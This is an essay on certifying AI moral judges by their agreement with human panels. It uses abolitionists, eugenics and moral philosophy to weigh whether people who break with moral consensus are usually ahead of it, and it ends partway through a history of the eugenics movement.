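# Eugenics and other enlightened moral causes later rejected, and what they imply for testing AI moral judges by agreement

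## The worry about moral foresight and the reply from eugenics

An agreement test certifies a moral judge by how often its verdicts match those of a chosen group of people. The judge may be a person, but most of the argument now concerns AI systems, which already give moral advice and make decisions with moral consequences. Critics object that such a test would fail anyone whose moral views were ahead of their time, such as the early opponents of slavery. One reply cites eugenics, which leading scientists and reformers promoted a century ago as humane and advanced, and which the public later came to see as a grave wrong. On this view, people who break with common moral opinion are often not ahead of it. Others conclude from the same history that agreement itself is an unsafe standard, since so many educated people could agree on eugenics.

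### Why anyone would test by agreement

Nobody has an answer key for ethics that is independent of human moral judgment. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath explained the problem in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. If a phone app forecasts rain within thirty minutes, anyone can check by going outside, without being a meteorologist or consulting a second app. Customers can tell a good cobbler by the shoes. But when two moral philosophers disagree, such as the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, a person can only find out which is more reliable by asking whose verdicts seem right, and that requires the same moral judgment that needed help in the first place. McGrath thinks we do get some feedback. Unrest in a society, for instance, is some evidence that the society is unjust. But evidence of that sort comes too slowly for a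 developer who wants to know this month whether a model judges well.

So developers ask people, and they also have a political reason to do so. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, point out that a machine built to reflect prevailing norms can have a sort of democratic legitimacy, whereas one built to an engineer's idea of moral progress reflects the outlook of that engineer, or at best of a small group.

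Researchers commonly test AI moral judges by agreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. They object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, in which case there is no single correct answer to match. An examiner can meet much of that objection by using only settled cases, meaning moral questions on which nearly everyone in the chosen group agrees. Nobody can prove by observation that poisoning a rival is wrong, but a model that approves of it is plainly faulty. The objection about foresight is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the settled cases themselves.

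### How the scoring works

The examiner gives a reference panel a list of short situations, and each member marks the conduct in each one as acceptable or wrong. The examiner throws out any question that divides the panel and uses the majority verdicts on the rest as the answer key. The judge under test then answers the remaining questions without seeing the key. The examiner compares the share of answers that match the key with a pass mark.

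Suppose the panel consists of respectable Philadelphia merchants in 1735, and the test has ten questions and a pass mark of nine. Two judges take the test, an opponent of slavery and a swindler.

| Situation | Panel | Opponent of slavery | Swindler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a business rival | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Beating a child for amusement | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Taking in an orphaned niece | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
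| Returning a lost purse | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Selling watered milk as whole | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| Lying in court to escape a debt | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| Breaking a promise to a dying friend to save money | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| Buying a slave at auction | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| Returning a runaway slave to the owner | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
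| Leaving slaves to one's children in a will | acceptable | wrong | acceptable |
| **Matches with the panel** | | **7 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

The opponent of slavery and the swindler both score 0.7 and fail, so the scores don't distinguish a judge who is right to depart from consensus (a foresighted dissenter) from one who is wrong to do so (a mistaken dissenter).

The result also depends on which questions the examiner chose. If two of the three questions about slavery had been replaced with ordinary questions about honesty, the opponent of slavery would have scored nine and passed. A foresighted judge fails only if the test includes several questions on an issue the panel gets wrong, or if the pass mark is very high.

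Real tests follow much the same routine with more questions. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for example, tells the model to read a dilemma and decide whether the main actor's behavior is morally acceptable or unacceptable. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people annotate each of 500 items and took the majority answer as the reference. The best models matched it on about 89% of items. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained an earlier system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, and it matched the crowd on 92.8% of unseen examples. Jiang and colleagues called those matches correct predictions. Machidon and colleagues were more careful, and described their majority answer as a point of comparison and "not as moral ground truth".

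### The worry

The opponent of slavery in the table resembles the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who denounced slaveholding in Pennsylvania in the 1730s, when most of his neighbors saw little wrong with it. The philosopher William MacAskill singles him out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage quoted in the blog post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), MacAskill recalls that many people mocked the abolitionists and concludes that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule. The post is hostile and complains that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with ending slavery and passes over revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. That may be good history, but the worry about testing doesn't depend on how slavery ended. It requires only that Lay was right and that a panel of his contemporaries would have marked him wrong.

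McGrath also mentions Jeremy Bentham, who seemed ahead of his time on the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill, who was ahead of his time on the position of women.

Despite what they say about legitimacy, Kenward and Sinclair argue that machines that make moral decisions could slow moral progress, which has come from minorities who won over a majority. People prefer machines whose moral decisions match their own, so manufacturers have a reason to build in the moral status quo. Users then hand their decisions over to the machines, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them, and reformers lose the chance to persuade those users. An agreement test would give manufacturers another reason to build in the status quo, because it would refuse a certificate to a machine that sided too often with the minority. *ProgressGym* (2024) similarly argues that a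 model trained on people's stated preferences also picks up the moral blind spots of their day.

The worry grows as the judge becomes more capable. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that a superintelligent system could reason about morals at a level no human can match, and that its ethics would inevitably diverge from ours. An examiner who scored such a system by its agreement with humans would record every improvement as an error. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that it might eventually want Claude's understanding of ethics to exceed its own. For now, it asks Claude to keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior" and to leave human oversight intact, because humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough for them to trust its judgment. This rule covers conduct, so Claude may disagree with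 people and say so without acting on the disagreement.

### The reply

A vanguard position, as used here, is a moral view that an educated minority holds and presents as ahead of common opinion. Abolition was one in the later eighteenth century, and eugenics was another in the late nineteenth.

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes eugenics as both a set of ideas and a social movement. Eugenicists aimed to improve the human stock over generations by influencing who had children. Positive eugenics meant encouraging childbearing among people eugenicists judged fit, and negative eugenics meant discouraging or preventing it among those they judged unfit, in some places by forced sterilization.

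Supporters of eugenics generally did not think of themselves as cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), seemingly well-intended scientists and policy makers of very different politics took up Galton's ideas in the early twentieth century. A position counts as overturned if it won serious educated support and people later widely rejected it as morally wrong, and eugenics is the example people raise most often.

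A follower of Galton who took an agreement test in 1890 might well have scored poorly against an ordinary panel. He could have complained, as sincerely as any abolitionist, that his moral views were ahead of the panel's. So if we count Lay's failure against the test, we should also count the eugenicist's failure in its favor.

Some would-be reformers take the reply seriously. *Avoiding Moral Fads?* is a post on a forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The writer would like to say that the movement would have opposed eugenics when many scientists and doctors supported it, but isn't confident that it would have. One commenter thinks it very likely that most members would have supported some form of eugenics, though perhaps not the killing. Guesses about what one would have believed in 1920 are easy to make, but these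 at least reflect badly on the movement of the people making them.

The post also lists lobotomy, whose inventor won a Nobel Prize for it, and recovered memory therapy, which led to false accusations of child abuse in the 1980s and 1990s. Another commenter notes that these examples don't fit well with eugenics. If the therapy had uncovered true memories, there would have been nothing wrong with using it, so its failure was mainly scientific. With eugenics, the moral error is easier to separate from the scientific one, because forced sterilization would need defending even if the biology had been sound.

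### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People on both sides of this argument tend to run three claims together:

- The test rejects most foresighted judges.
- Most of the judges the test rejects are foresighted.
- The answer key is itself wrong.

Lay's case is evidence that the test rejects foresighted judges, but not that rejected judges are mostly foresighted. Suppose a hundred judges fail the Philadelphia test, five for opposing slavery and ninety-five for approving of fraud. Every foresighted judge has failed, yet anyone who picked a failed judge at random and trusted that judge on the disputed questions would be wrong nineteen times in twenty. The real proportions are an empirical question that a list of heroes can't answer. Eugenics matters here because it adds well-meaning people to the failures. A well-meaning professor with a theory of human improvement is harder to discount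 than a swindler, because the professor looks a good deal like a foresighted dissenter until the theory goes wrong.

A wrong answer key is a separate problem from the worry about foresight, but the two overlap a little, because a dissenter can show foresight only where the panel has made a mistake. Anyone who grants that Lay was right therefore grants that the merchants' key was wrong on three questions out of ten. A test with a few wrong answers in its key will still catch most swindlers, but if many are wrong, the people who pass will be those who share the panel's errors. Pierson and Gibert put the general difficulty to McGrath, arguing that people with unreliable moral judgment will pick others with unreliable judgment as experts because they agree with them, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one. McGrath agreed that the problem was deep.

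A panel of professors from the 1920s, most of whom had come to support sterilization, would have failed people who objected to it and certified people who did not. So eugenics can support the case for the test on who gets rejected but weaken it on whether the answer key is right. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence and is examined below.

### Whether later opinion is the better judge

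"Overturned" means only that people later rejected a position. Treating that rejection as proof of error assumes that later opinion is more reliable than the opinion it replaced. Critics of the test rely on this assumption about as much as its defenders do, since the usual evidence that Lay was foresighted is that everyone came to agree with him.

In *Future-proof ethics*, the writer Holden Karnofsky argued that most people's ethics rests on intuitions they absorb from their peers, and that anyone who wants to be morally ahead of their time needs a different approach. A reader raised the difficulty in a comment, asking what could compel a conservative Christian from hundreds of years ago to accept today's moral verdicts. The reader suggested that morality had perhaps simply shifted. If so, calling the shift progress is circular, because it judges the past by the standards of the present.

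Karnofsky answers in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that by moral progress he means changes that the person considering them regards as improvements, not just any changes that occur. The person might see them as improvements because they come closer to an objective truth, because they rest on better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. Karnofsky expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality this way, and admits he has nothing to say to those who see it as a random change.

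This removes the circle, but it also means that a defender of the agreement test can no longer refute eugenics by pointing out that later opinion rejected it. Nobody should want to argue that way, because educated opinion on this subject was worse in 1925 than in 1850. The case against eugenics has to rest on reasons that a person can state and check.

Some philosophers now defend a "liberal" eugenics, in which parents are free to decide, with the help of genetic testing, what sort of children to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even these philosophers hold that past eugenic practices were morally wrong. One of them, Nicholas Agar, calls the old programs' views of race, intelligence and genetics "hopelessly wrong". Almost everyone now rejects the coercion and the bad science, but choosing among embryos to have healthier children still has serious defenders and critics.

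## Are people who break with moral consensus usually ahead of it?

People who trust moral dissenters usually start from the dreadful record of common opinion. In a 2010 newspaper article, quoted at length in *What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah listed practices our ancestors accepted. Almost everywhere, people once thought a father had a duty to beat his wife and children, and a man could be hanged for homosexuality. The Catholic Church approved of waterboarding. The United States and other countries in the Americas kept plantation slavery through the middle of the nineteenth century. Lynch mobs tortured and burned people at picnics well into the twentieth. Appiah expects our descendants to wonder what we were thinking, too.

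In any of those periods, the people who objected would have failed an agreement test. So a judge who breaks with common opinion on a serious matter seems to have a fair chance of being ahead of it. Skeptics reply that historians write about the dissenters who turned out to be right and leave out the others, which makes dissenters look right more often than they are. These two arguments are more compatible than they appear.

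### Two arguments for an undiscovered catastrophe

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues from the historical record that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing (nearer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of a society share responsibility. He gives two arguments, neither of which requires identifying the catastrophe.

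The inductive argument starts from the record of other societies, nearly all of which oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, or routinely tortured prisoners. Williams suspects that many of those responsible were sincere. The Romans crucified people and kept slaves, but congratulated themselves on being civilized because they had given up human sacrifice. This was progress, but they couldn't tell how much progress remained, and neither can we. If a generation ever gets everything right, its parents will probably have gotten nearly everything right. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is probably not the one.

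Williams admits that he isn't a historian and that the point about sincerity is largely his own impression. But the argument needs only enough sincere wrongdoers to show that people can mean well, agree with everyone around them and still take part in something monstrous.

Williams's disjunctive argument starts from the number of ways a society can go wrong. We could be mistaken about who counts morally, how severely to punish, how much we owe the world's poor or what we owe future generations, and there may be problems nobody has raised yet. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of fifteen such matters, that our practice is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen are independent, the chance that none is a catastrophe is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is. Williams thinks these figures are conservative, since a full list would be longer and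 some of the risks are higher than 5%.

These figures imply that most heretics are wrong, even though they also look like an argument for listening to them. If fifteen dissenters each accuse society of a catastrophe on a different one of the fifteen matters, and each has a 5% chance of being right, on average fewer than one of them will be. So it can be more likely than not that a society is committing a catastrophe, even though nearly everyone who accuses it of one is mistaken. With thirty matters and a 10% risk on each, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 96%, but on average nine accusers in ten are still mistaken.

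Dissenters can also err in opposite directions. If a human fetus has the same right to life as an adult, Williams writes, the United States has tolerated something like a million murders a year for decades. If sentience matters most, the catastrophe may be the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year, even if a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a person. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, American culture has pressed a million or so women a year into life-changing burdens for nothing. Each of these views has supporters today, and they can't all be right.

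Perhaps for this reason, Williams advises societies to invest heavily in finding their mistakes and to keep their laws easy to change, rather than to follow the dissenters. He scorns the Congress that wrote Prohibition into the American constitution, because it assumed that it knew better than later legislators with experience of the ban. He also concedes that drastic measures taken for the sake of progress might themselves need reversing. One measure he would consider, if it worked, is a medical system that concentrates on keeping people productive rather than on prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the elderly and dying. That proposal could have fit into a eugenicist's program, which lends some support to his warning about drastic measures.

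### Getting ahead by system

The fifteen dissenters do badly partly because the calculation treats society's possible errors as unrelated. If many of those errors came from a single bad habit, such as ignoring the interests of people outside one's own group, someone who broke the habit would be right about many things at once.

That is roughly the hope behind *Future-proof ethics*, in which Karnofsky sets out his alternative to the intuitions people absorb from their peers. He thinks several things distort those intuitions. People believe what suits them, or what is fashionable, and they mistake their discomfort with unfamiliar people for a moral judgment. They also judge complicated matters, such as the effects of an economic policy, more or less at random. He proposes to correct for this with an approach that has three parts:

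- **Systemization.** Choose a few principles, examine them hard, and derive other moral views from them instead of judging case by case.
- **Thin utilitarianism.** Give every benefit and harm a consistent weight. If saving one child from drowning matters more than educating another, it must matter some definite number of times more, and enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Karnofsky takes from the economist John Harsanyi an argument that anyone whose ethics rests on other people's needs and wants will end up with something like this.
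- **Sentientism.** Count every being that can feel pleasure and suffering, including farm animals and perhaps some computer programs.

His evidence that this approach gets ahead of its time is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham called for the abolition of slavery, the death penalty and the physical punishment of children. He also supported equal rights for women, the right to divorce and the decriminalization of homosexual acts, and was an early advocate for animals. He died in 1832, long before most of these views were common, and few people of any period could match his record.

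Karnofsky doesn't fully endorse the system, and he won't let it override some rules, such as not deceiving people. He also concedes in a footnote to *Future-proof ethics* that the track record is suggestive rather than conclusive. It may show only that people drawn to utilitarianism tend to make moral judgments that are ahead of their time. That weaker claim would be nearly as useful for picking a reliable moral judge, because being drawn to the system would still be a sign of foresight even if the system didn't produce it.

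### How good the utilitarian record is

It is hard to tell from so few people whether they do go together. Admirers of the utilitarian record usually add John Stuart Mill, who argued in Parliament for women's suffrage, and Henry Sidgwick, who promoted women's education. That makes three philosophers, and they were not independent of one another. Mill's father was a friend of Bentham and raised his son on Bentham's ideas, and Sidgwick learned a good deal from Mill.

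Their record is also more mixed than the usual list suggests. Mill worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and defended what he called "vigorous despotism" over colonized peoples. Bentham spent years promoting the Panopticon, a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any of the inmates at any time, and their loss of privacy doesn't seem to have troubled him. Sidgwick was equivocal at best about empire and race.

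Admirers of the three often contrast them with Immanuel Kant, who looks worse on several subjects. He wrote racist things, thought women should not vote and considered homosexuality an unmentionable vice. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he attacked slavery and European colonialism and proposed a federation of states to keep the peace. On empire he was ahead of Mill, who wrote some sixty years later. As with the ten questions in the Philadelphia test, the scores depend on which subjects the examiner picks. The utilitarians would look somewhat worse on a list with several questions about colonies and prisons.

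Mill's view of empire was not simply a lapse from his utilitarian principles, because he thought despotism could be good for the people under it. Someone trying to do the most good still relies on their beliefs about what does good, and Mill, as an official of the East India Company, was not well placed to check his.

It is also unclear what made these men foresighted. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine the broader claim that moral progress often happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs, and conclude that nobody has good evidence for it. They illustrate one difficulty with an imaginary study that finds more lung cancer among people who carry a phone in their breast pocket. The phones may be harmless, since many of these people keep them there only because cigarettes fill their other pockets. A correlation does not show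 that one thing causes another until someone has ruled out a third thing that causes both.

In Bentham's case, the third factor may be that he lived in England, where people argued early for the rights of women and against cruelty to animals. Margaret Fell, an early Quaker, defended women's right to preach in the seventeenth century, and the English colony of Massachusetts passed a law against cruelty to animals in 1641. Humphrey Primatt published a book against such cruelty in 1776, before Bentham had published his main work on morals. Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* came out in 1792, and Mill's *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. Comparable ideas seem to have caught on later in Germany, where Kant's followers lived. They weren't confined to England, though. In France, the Marquis de Condorcet was campaigning against slavery and for women's votes by 1790. Neither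 he nor Benjamin Lay, who died when Bentham was a boy, needed Bentham's system to reach their views.

Even Bentham may not have got all his views from the system. By his own account he first became concerned about the position of women at eleven, so he may have had the sympathy first and worked out the theory afterwards. Hill and Sevilla, who looked into the history of women's rights and animal welfare, distinguish philosophers who come up with new moral insights from those who lend respectability to insights that others already have. If Bentham and Mill mostly did the second, they deserve credit for courage and clear argument, but a wider circle of people deserves the credit for foresight.

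Bentham also kept some of his unpopular views from the public. The forum post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes Peter Singer on two examples. When Bentham argued for giving all men the vote, he told colleagues that he would have included women but for the ridicule, which might have defeated the whole proposal. He also wrote several essays against the criminalization of sodomy and published none of them in his lifetime. An examiner who questioned him in public might have heard conventional answers on both subjects and passed him. We know what he thought because he was famous enough for people to read his papers after his death. An unknown clerk who left the same essays unpublished would be missing from the record, as would a clerk whose unpublished essays were appalling.

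### A utilitarian on the other side

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer and later a judge, is a half-forgotten utilitarian whose father and grandfather had worked to abolish slavery. In 1873 he published *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, an attack on Mill. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stephen came to favor utilitarianism through Bentham. He nevertheless believed that men had "greater intellectual force" and "greater vigour of character" than women, and that marriage law should treat the sexes differently. He thought the inequality was good for women.

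Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* traces much of the quarrel between Stephen and Mill to their views of human nature. Mill trusted people to run their own lives, while Stephen thought most people were selfish and idle and wanted law, religion and public opinion to keep them in order. Given that view, he thought traditional marriage served the general happiness, so he could oppose Mill on women's rights without giving up the utilitarianism they shared.

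Stephen seems close enough to a utilitarian to count as one. He said that he was one "in a certain sense", which the Kirk Center takes to mean only that a moral system must make some reference to happiness. Liberty Fund describes his utilitarianism as a habit of weighing advantages and disadvantages rather than a technical doctrine. But a reviewer in The Spectator in 1873 understood him to believe that the only ultimate test of right was whether an action tended to produce happiness, and placed him in Bentham's school rather than Mill's. A definition strict enough to exclude Stephen might also exclude Mill, who altered Bentham's theory a good deal.

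One counterexample matters a lot in a sample of three. Stephen's obscurity also suggests why the sample looks as it does. Law & Liberty quotes the critic Roger Kimball, who thinks Stephen got the better of the argument and complains that Mill's doctrines "have taken the world by storm" and left Stephen a footnote. This implies that people who look up what the great utilitarians thought about women will find Mill, who is famous partly because his side won. They may miss others like Stephen, and nobody knows how many there were.

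### The failures nobody remembers

Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, made a general version of this point in a *New York Times* essay shortly before the 2024 American election. American progressives are fond of Martin Luther King's saying that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice. Cass thinks the saying has persuaded young activists that whatever radical idea they take up next will someday be common sense. He argues that this belief reflects survivorship bias, the error of judging all radical ideas by the ones that succeeded and that people remember.

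If we combine his argument with the examples in *Avoiding Moral Fads?*, it runs as follows:

1. People estimate how often moral reformers are right from the reformers they have heard of.
2. They have mostly heard of the ones who succeeded, because history books present victories such as the civil rights movement as turning points and pass over causes that fizzled out.
3. So the reformers people have heard of would look impressive even if most reformers had been wrong.
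4. Some of the causes that turned out badly had educated and well-meaning supporters and the approval of scientists. Eugenics did, and so did lobotomy, which doctors performed on tens of thousands of people.
5. Thoughtful people at the time had trouble telling these causes from the good ones, and we have no strong reason to think that we would have done better.
6. So the fact that a thoughtful, sincere person has broken with common opinion is weak evidence that the person is ahead of it.

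*Avoiding Moral Fads?* illustrates the second step with two middle schools in one district that were named after once-admired educators. The district renamed both only a few years before the post, in large part because of the men's links to eugenics. For decades, people had apparently remembered the educators but forgotten the cause. Failed causes can disappear even from the reputations of the people who championed them. Queer Majority's *The Arc of the Moral Universe Doesn’t Bend Itself*, which made much the same argument as Cass in December 2025, also recalls that some leading French intellectuals petitioned in the 1970s to decriminalize sex between adults and children under fifteen, a petition that few of their admirers mention.

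Survivorship bias is a good reason to distrust the share of remembered moral causes that were right, but it can't show whether the share among all causes is high or low. Suppose reformers championed a hundred causes and twenty were right. If history books record eighteen of those twenty and only two of the eighty wrong ones, nine in ten of the recorded causes will be right, although the true share is one in five. Now suppose eighty of the hundred were right, and the books record seventy-two of those and eight of the twenty wrong ones. Nine in ten of the recorded causes will again be right, but the true share is four in five.

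The bias also makes people remember common opinion as worse than it was. Appiah's list contains only practices that people later condemned. It leaves out the enormous number of ordinary verdicts that common opinion got right and kept, such as that it is wrong to poison a rival or lie in court. It also leaves out bad reforms that the public rejected, since a reform that never happened has no victims to remember. A fair comparison would count all of these verdicts, just as it would count all of the reformers' causes.

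Williams can fairly reply that his argument concerns how bad the mistakes were, not just how many there were. A society that judges a thousand matters correctly but keeps slaves is still committing a moral catastrophe, even though an examiner who only counted correct judgments would give it an excellent score.

*The Narrowing Circle* extends the complaint about omitted cases to moral progress as a whole. People often describe progress as the gradual extension of moral concern from the family to the nation, then to humanity and perhaps to animals. The essay objects that this history leaves out everything modern people have stopped caring about. Ancient Greeks took the wishes of their gods seriously in matters of state and honored the gods' property, whereas modern people build over sacred sites when it pays. Most readers will reply that this wrongs nobody because the gods don't exist, but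 then what changed was people's beliefs about facts, not their kindness. The essay quotes C. S. Lewis, who made the same point about witches. The reason we don't execute witches is that we don't think there are any, and a man who sets no mousetraps because he believes he has no mice is not being humane.

The essay raises another puzzle for anyone who hopes to get ahead of moral opinion. If we can already tell which of our views our descendants will reject, why haven't we rejected them? It compares this to the belief that market prices already reflect whatever traders can foresee. It suggests that moral opinion may be less efficient, since most people are set in their ways and someone unusually clever or attentive might get ahead of them. Karnofsky's position depends on this being true, and the history of slavery suggests that it sometimes is.

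### What defenders of dissent can say in return

A list of disgraced causes is no better than a list of heroes as a guide to how often reformers are right, because critics of reform can choose their examples as selectively as its admirers do. Snow (2025), in *No, Eugenics Doesn't Discredit Progressive Liberalism*, complains that American conservatives bring up the eugenics of early twentieth-century liberals to avoid arguing about welfare or abortion on the merits. Snow is willing to grant that racism ran through the worldview that led Woodrow Wilson to support an eight-hour working day, but people who support it now don't do so for Wilson's reasons.

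A cause can also lose public support without being wrong. Cass opens with Kamala Harris, who in October 2024 dismissed a question about her earlier support for giving driver's licenses, college tuition and free health care to undocumented immigrants by saying that it was five years ago. Her answer may show that the policies had become politically embarrassing, but five years of unpopularity doesn't prove that they were morally wrong. A group of Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, and half a century later Lay's neighbors still saw little wrong with it. By Cass's standard, opposition to slavery would have looked like another short-lived idea.

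Some causes have stayed in that condition for a very long time. In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict, quoted in *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, forbidding the slaughter of living beings in his domain. More than two thousand years later most people still eat meat, much of it from factory farms. Appiah included industrial meat production in his list of practices that future generations will condemn, but nobody can yet tell whether concern for animals is a failed cause or an unfinished one. Any count of reformers' successes has to allow for such cases.

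The most important reply is that Williams's inductive argument doesn't depend on reformers. Its premise is that nearly every society has accepted something terrible, which would be true even if every reformer had been wrong. Reformers' mistakes can even add to the evidence, because a bad cause that wins over enough people becomes common opinion, and its victims then belong on Appiah's list. Eugenics, for example, began as a minority view and entered the law of several countries.

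Breaking with consensus is therefore poor evidence of foresight, though people who agree with it can still take part in a catastrophe. It would help to be able to tell good dissent from bad without waiting a century. Green reports Appiah's three signs that a practice is headed for condemnation: people have already heard the arguments against it, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments, and its supporters avoid learning uncomfortable facts about it. Slavery showed all three. The signs are less useful for judging a new idea. Eugenicists were proposing to change custom and had plenty of moral arguments, so the second sign would have given little warning.

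A commenter on *Avoiding Moral Fads?* suggests a different safeguard, adopting a few rules and keeping to them even when a good argument seems to justify an exception. Someone with a rule against operating on people without their consent could have believed everything eugenicists said about heredity and still refused to sterilize anyone by force. The commenter admits that this rule would have allowed lobotomies on patients whose doctors had talked them into it. Keeping to fixed rules is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's advice to follow principles wherever they lead, although his refusal to deceive people for the greater good is a rule of the same kind.

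Fixed rules can protect bad customs as well as block bad reforms. Slaveholders often defended slavery by citing the rule against taking people's property. A rule against using force on people who have done nothing to deserve it would have been better, because it condemns both slavery and forced sterilization. Lay's neighbors in the 1730s and the professors of the 1920s could have applied it without knowing what later generations would think.

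## Eugenics as a cause of scientists and reformers

Eugenics began with a magazine article that Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, published in 1865. Indiana passed a sterilization law in 1907. By the mid-1930s more than half of the American states had such laws, as did Germany, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and two Canadian provinces.

### Galton's proposal

In *Hereditary Talent and Character*, Galton noted that breeders could shape the bodies of animals almost at will, and he believed that breeding could control mental qualities just as well. He had no experiment to cite, because nobody had ever bred an animal for general intelligence. He explained that clever dogs make poor servants. He admitted that he was arguing from analogy and couldn't prove the point.

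Galton counted how often eminent people had eminent relatives. One biographical work listed 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853, and he found 102 family relationships among them. He looked at 39 Lord Chancellors, the most senior figures in English law, and found that 13 had relatives of great eminence. He knew that a great man's son had a head start, so he counted again using only men of science and literature, who he thought got no help from their families beyond a good education. Of 330 such men, 51 still had distinguished relatives. But few families could afford a good education, and those that could usually had useful friends as well, so his figures showed that eminence ran in families without showing why.

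Galton soon gave the idea a moral purpose. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), as quoted in Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton*, he held that each generation has enormous power over the natural gifts of those that follow. He called it "the duty we owe to humanity" to study that power and use it for the good of future people. Williams counts what we owe to future generations among the matters on which a society may be going badly wrong without knowing it, so Galton was at least asking a good question.

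Thomas Leonard writes in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that Galton's proposal was essentially ignored for a generation. The English economics writer W. R. Greg suggested in 1868 that only the nation's elite should father children, but recognized that this would not happen soon. Galton called his project "stirpiculture" before settling on "eugenics" in 1883. When H. G. Wells later said that he preferred "stirpiculture," Galton pointed out, in his reply to critics of a 1904 lecture, that he had coined that word too.

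By then governments were doing much more than they had in the 1860s. Leonard, following the historian Diane Paul, thinks that eugenic laws became possible only with the rise of the welfare state, because only an active state could carry out such a plan. The science also seemed firmer. In 1900 botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which showed that plants pass on some traits in regular ratios, and many biologists expected human character to follow similar rules.

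In 1904, aged eighty-two, Galton gave the lecture *Eugenics: Its Definition, Scope, and Aims* to the Sociological Society in London. He proposed research into heredity, a register of "thriving" families, and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages, but not sterilization. He hoped eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion", but warned that hasty action would discredit it.

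Galton also explained why he thought eugenics could avoid moral controversy. He imagined a philosophic sparrow going round a zoo at night and asking the animals about morality. Predators would disagree with their prey, and the cuckoo would object to maternal affection. But every animal would agree that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. Among humans, he thought, nearly everyone except "cranks" would count health, energy, ability, manliness and courtesy as good qualities.

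Galton founded eugenics on the nearly settled view that health is better than sickness. People still agree on that, but their agreement doesn't establish what they may do to another person to make the next generation healthier.

### Why it looked kind and scientific

Supporters of eugenics saw that poverty, crime, drunkenness and mental disability ran in families, much as Galton had found that eminence did, and concluded that children inherited them. They also saw that the poor had more children than the rich, and that charity and medicine kept more of those children alive than in the past. If all this was right, each generation would be worse than the last, partly because of charity and medicine. Henry Farnam, a Yale economist whom Leonard quotes, wrote in 1888 that society's "very improvements" were setting forces to work that would "multiply the unfit".

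In 1907 the British socialist Sidney Webb, repeating a figure from the statistician Karl Pearson, wrote that a quarter of the country's parents were producing half of the next generation. If this quarter were the "unfit", their children all took after them, and birth rates stayed the same, each unfit parent would have three times as many children as each of the others. The unfit would grow from a quarter of the population to half in the next generation, three-quarters in the one after, and nine-tenths in the one after that. Geneticists later refuted the assumption that the children would all take after their parents, but a reader who accepted it in 1907 had reason to think the matter urgent.

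Eugenicists could also present their remedy as gentle. Galton said in his lecture that nature improves a species "blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly", whereas people could do it "providently, quickly, and kindly". Sterilization even looked merciful compared with the usual alternative of locking people up for as long as they could have children. Virginia's 1924 law declared that many patients in state institutions could safely go home and support themselves if they could no longer have children.

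The New Republic's *The Dark History of Liberal Reform* quotes a similar argument from *A Civic Biology*, the high school textbook at the center of the 1925 trial of John Scopes for teaching evolution in Tennessee. In it, George William Hunter wrote that if degenerate families were lower animals, "we would probably kill them off". He added that humanity would not allow that, but asylums could keep the sexes apart.

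Supporters cared about the statistics as much as the kindness. Pearson, who later held the chair of eugenics that Galton endowed at University College London, promised to abandon "verbal discussion for statistical facts". Leonard notes that many of the economists who ranked human groups were pioneers of statistics and believed it made social science scientific. In a 1911 survey of eugenics for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the economist James Field ranked it among the most hopeful applications of science to social reform. Eugenics also reached the public through contests at American county fairs, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges assessed families much as they assessed livestock.

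### From socialists to reactionaries

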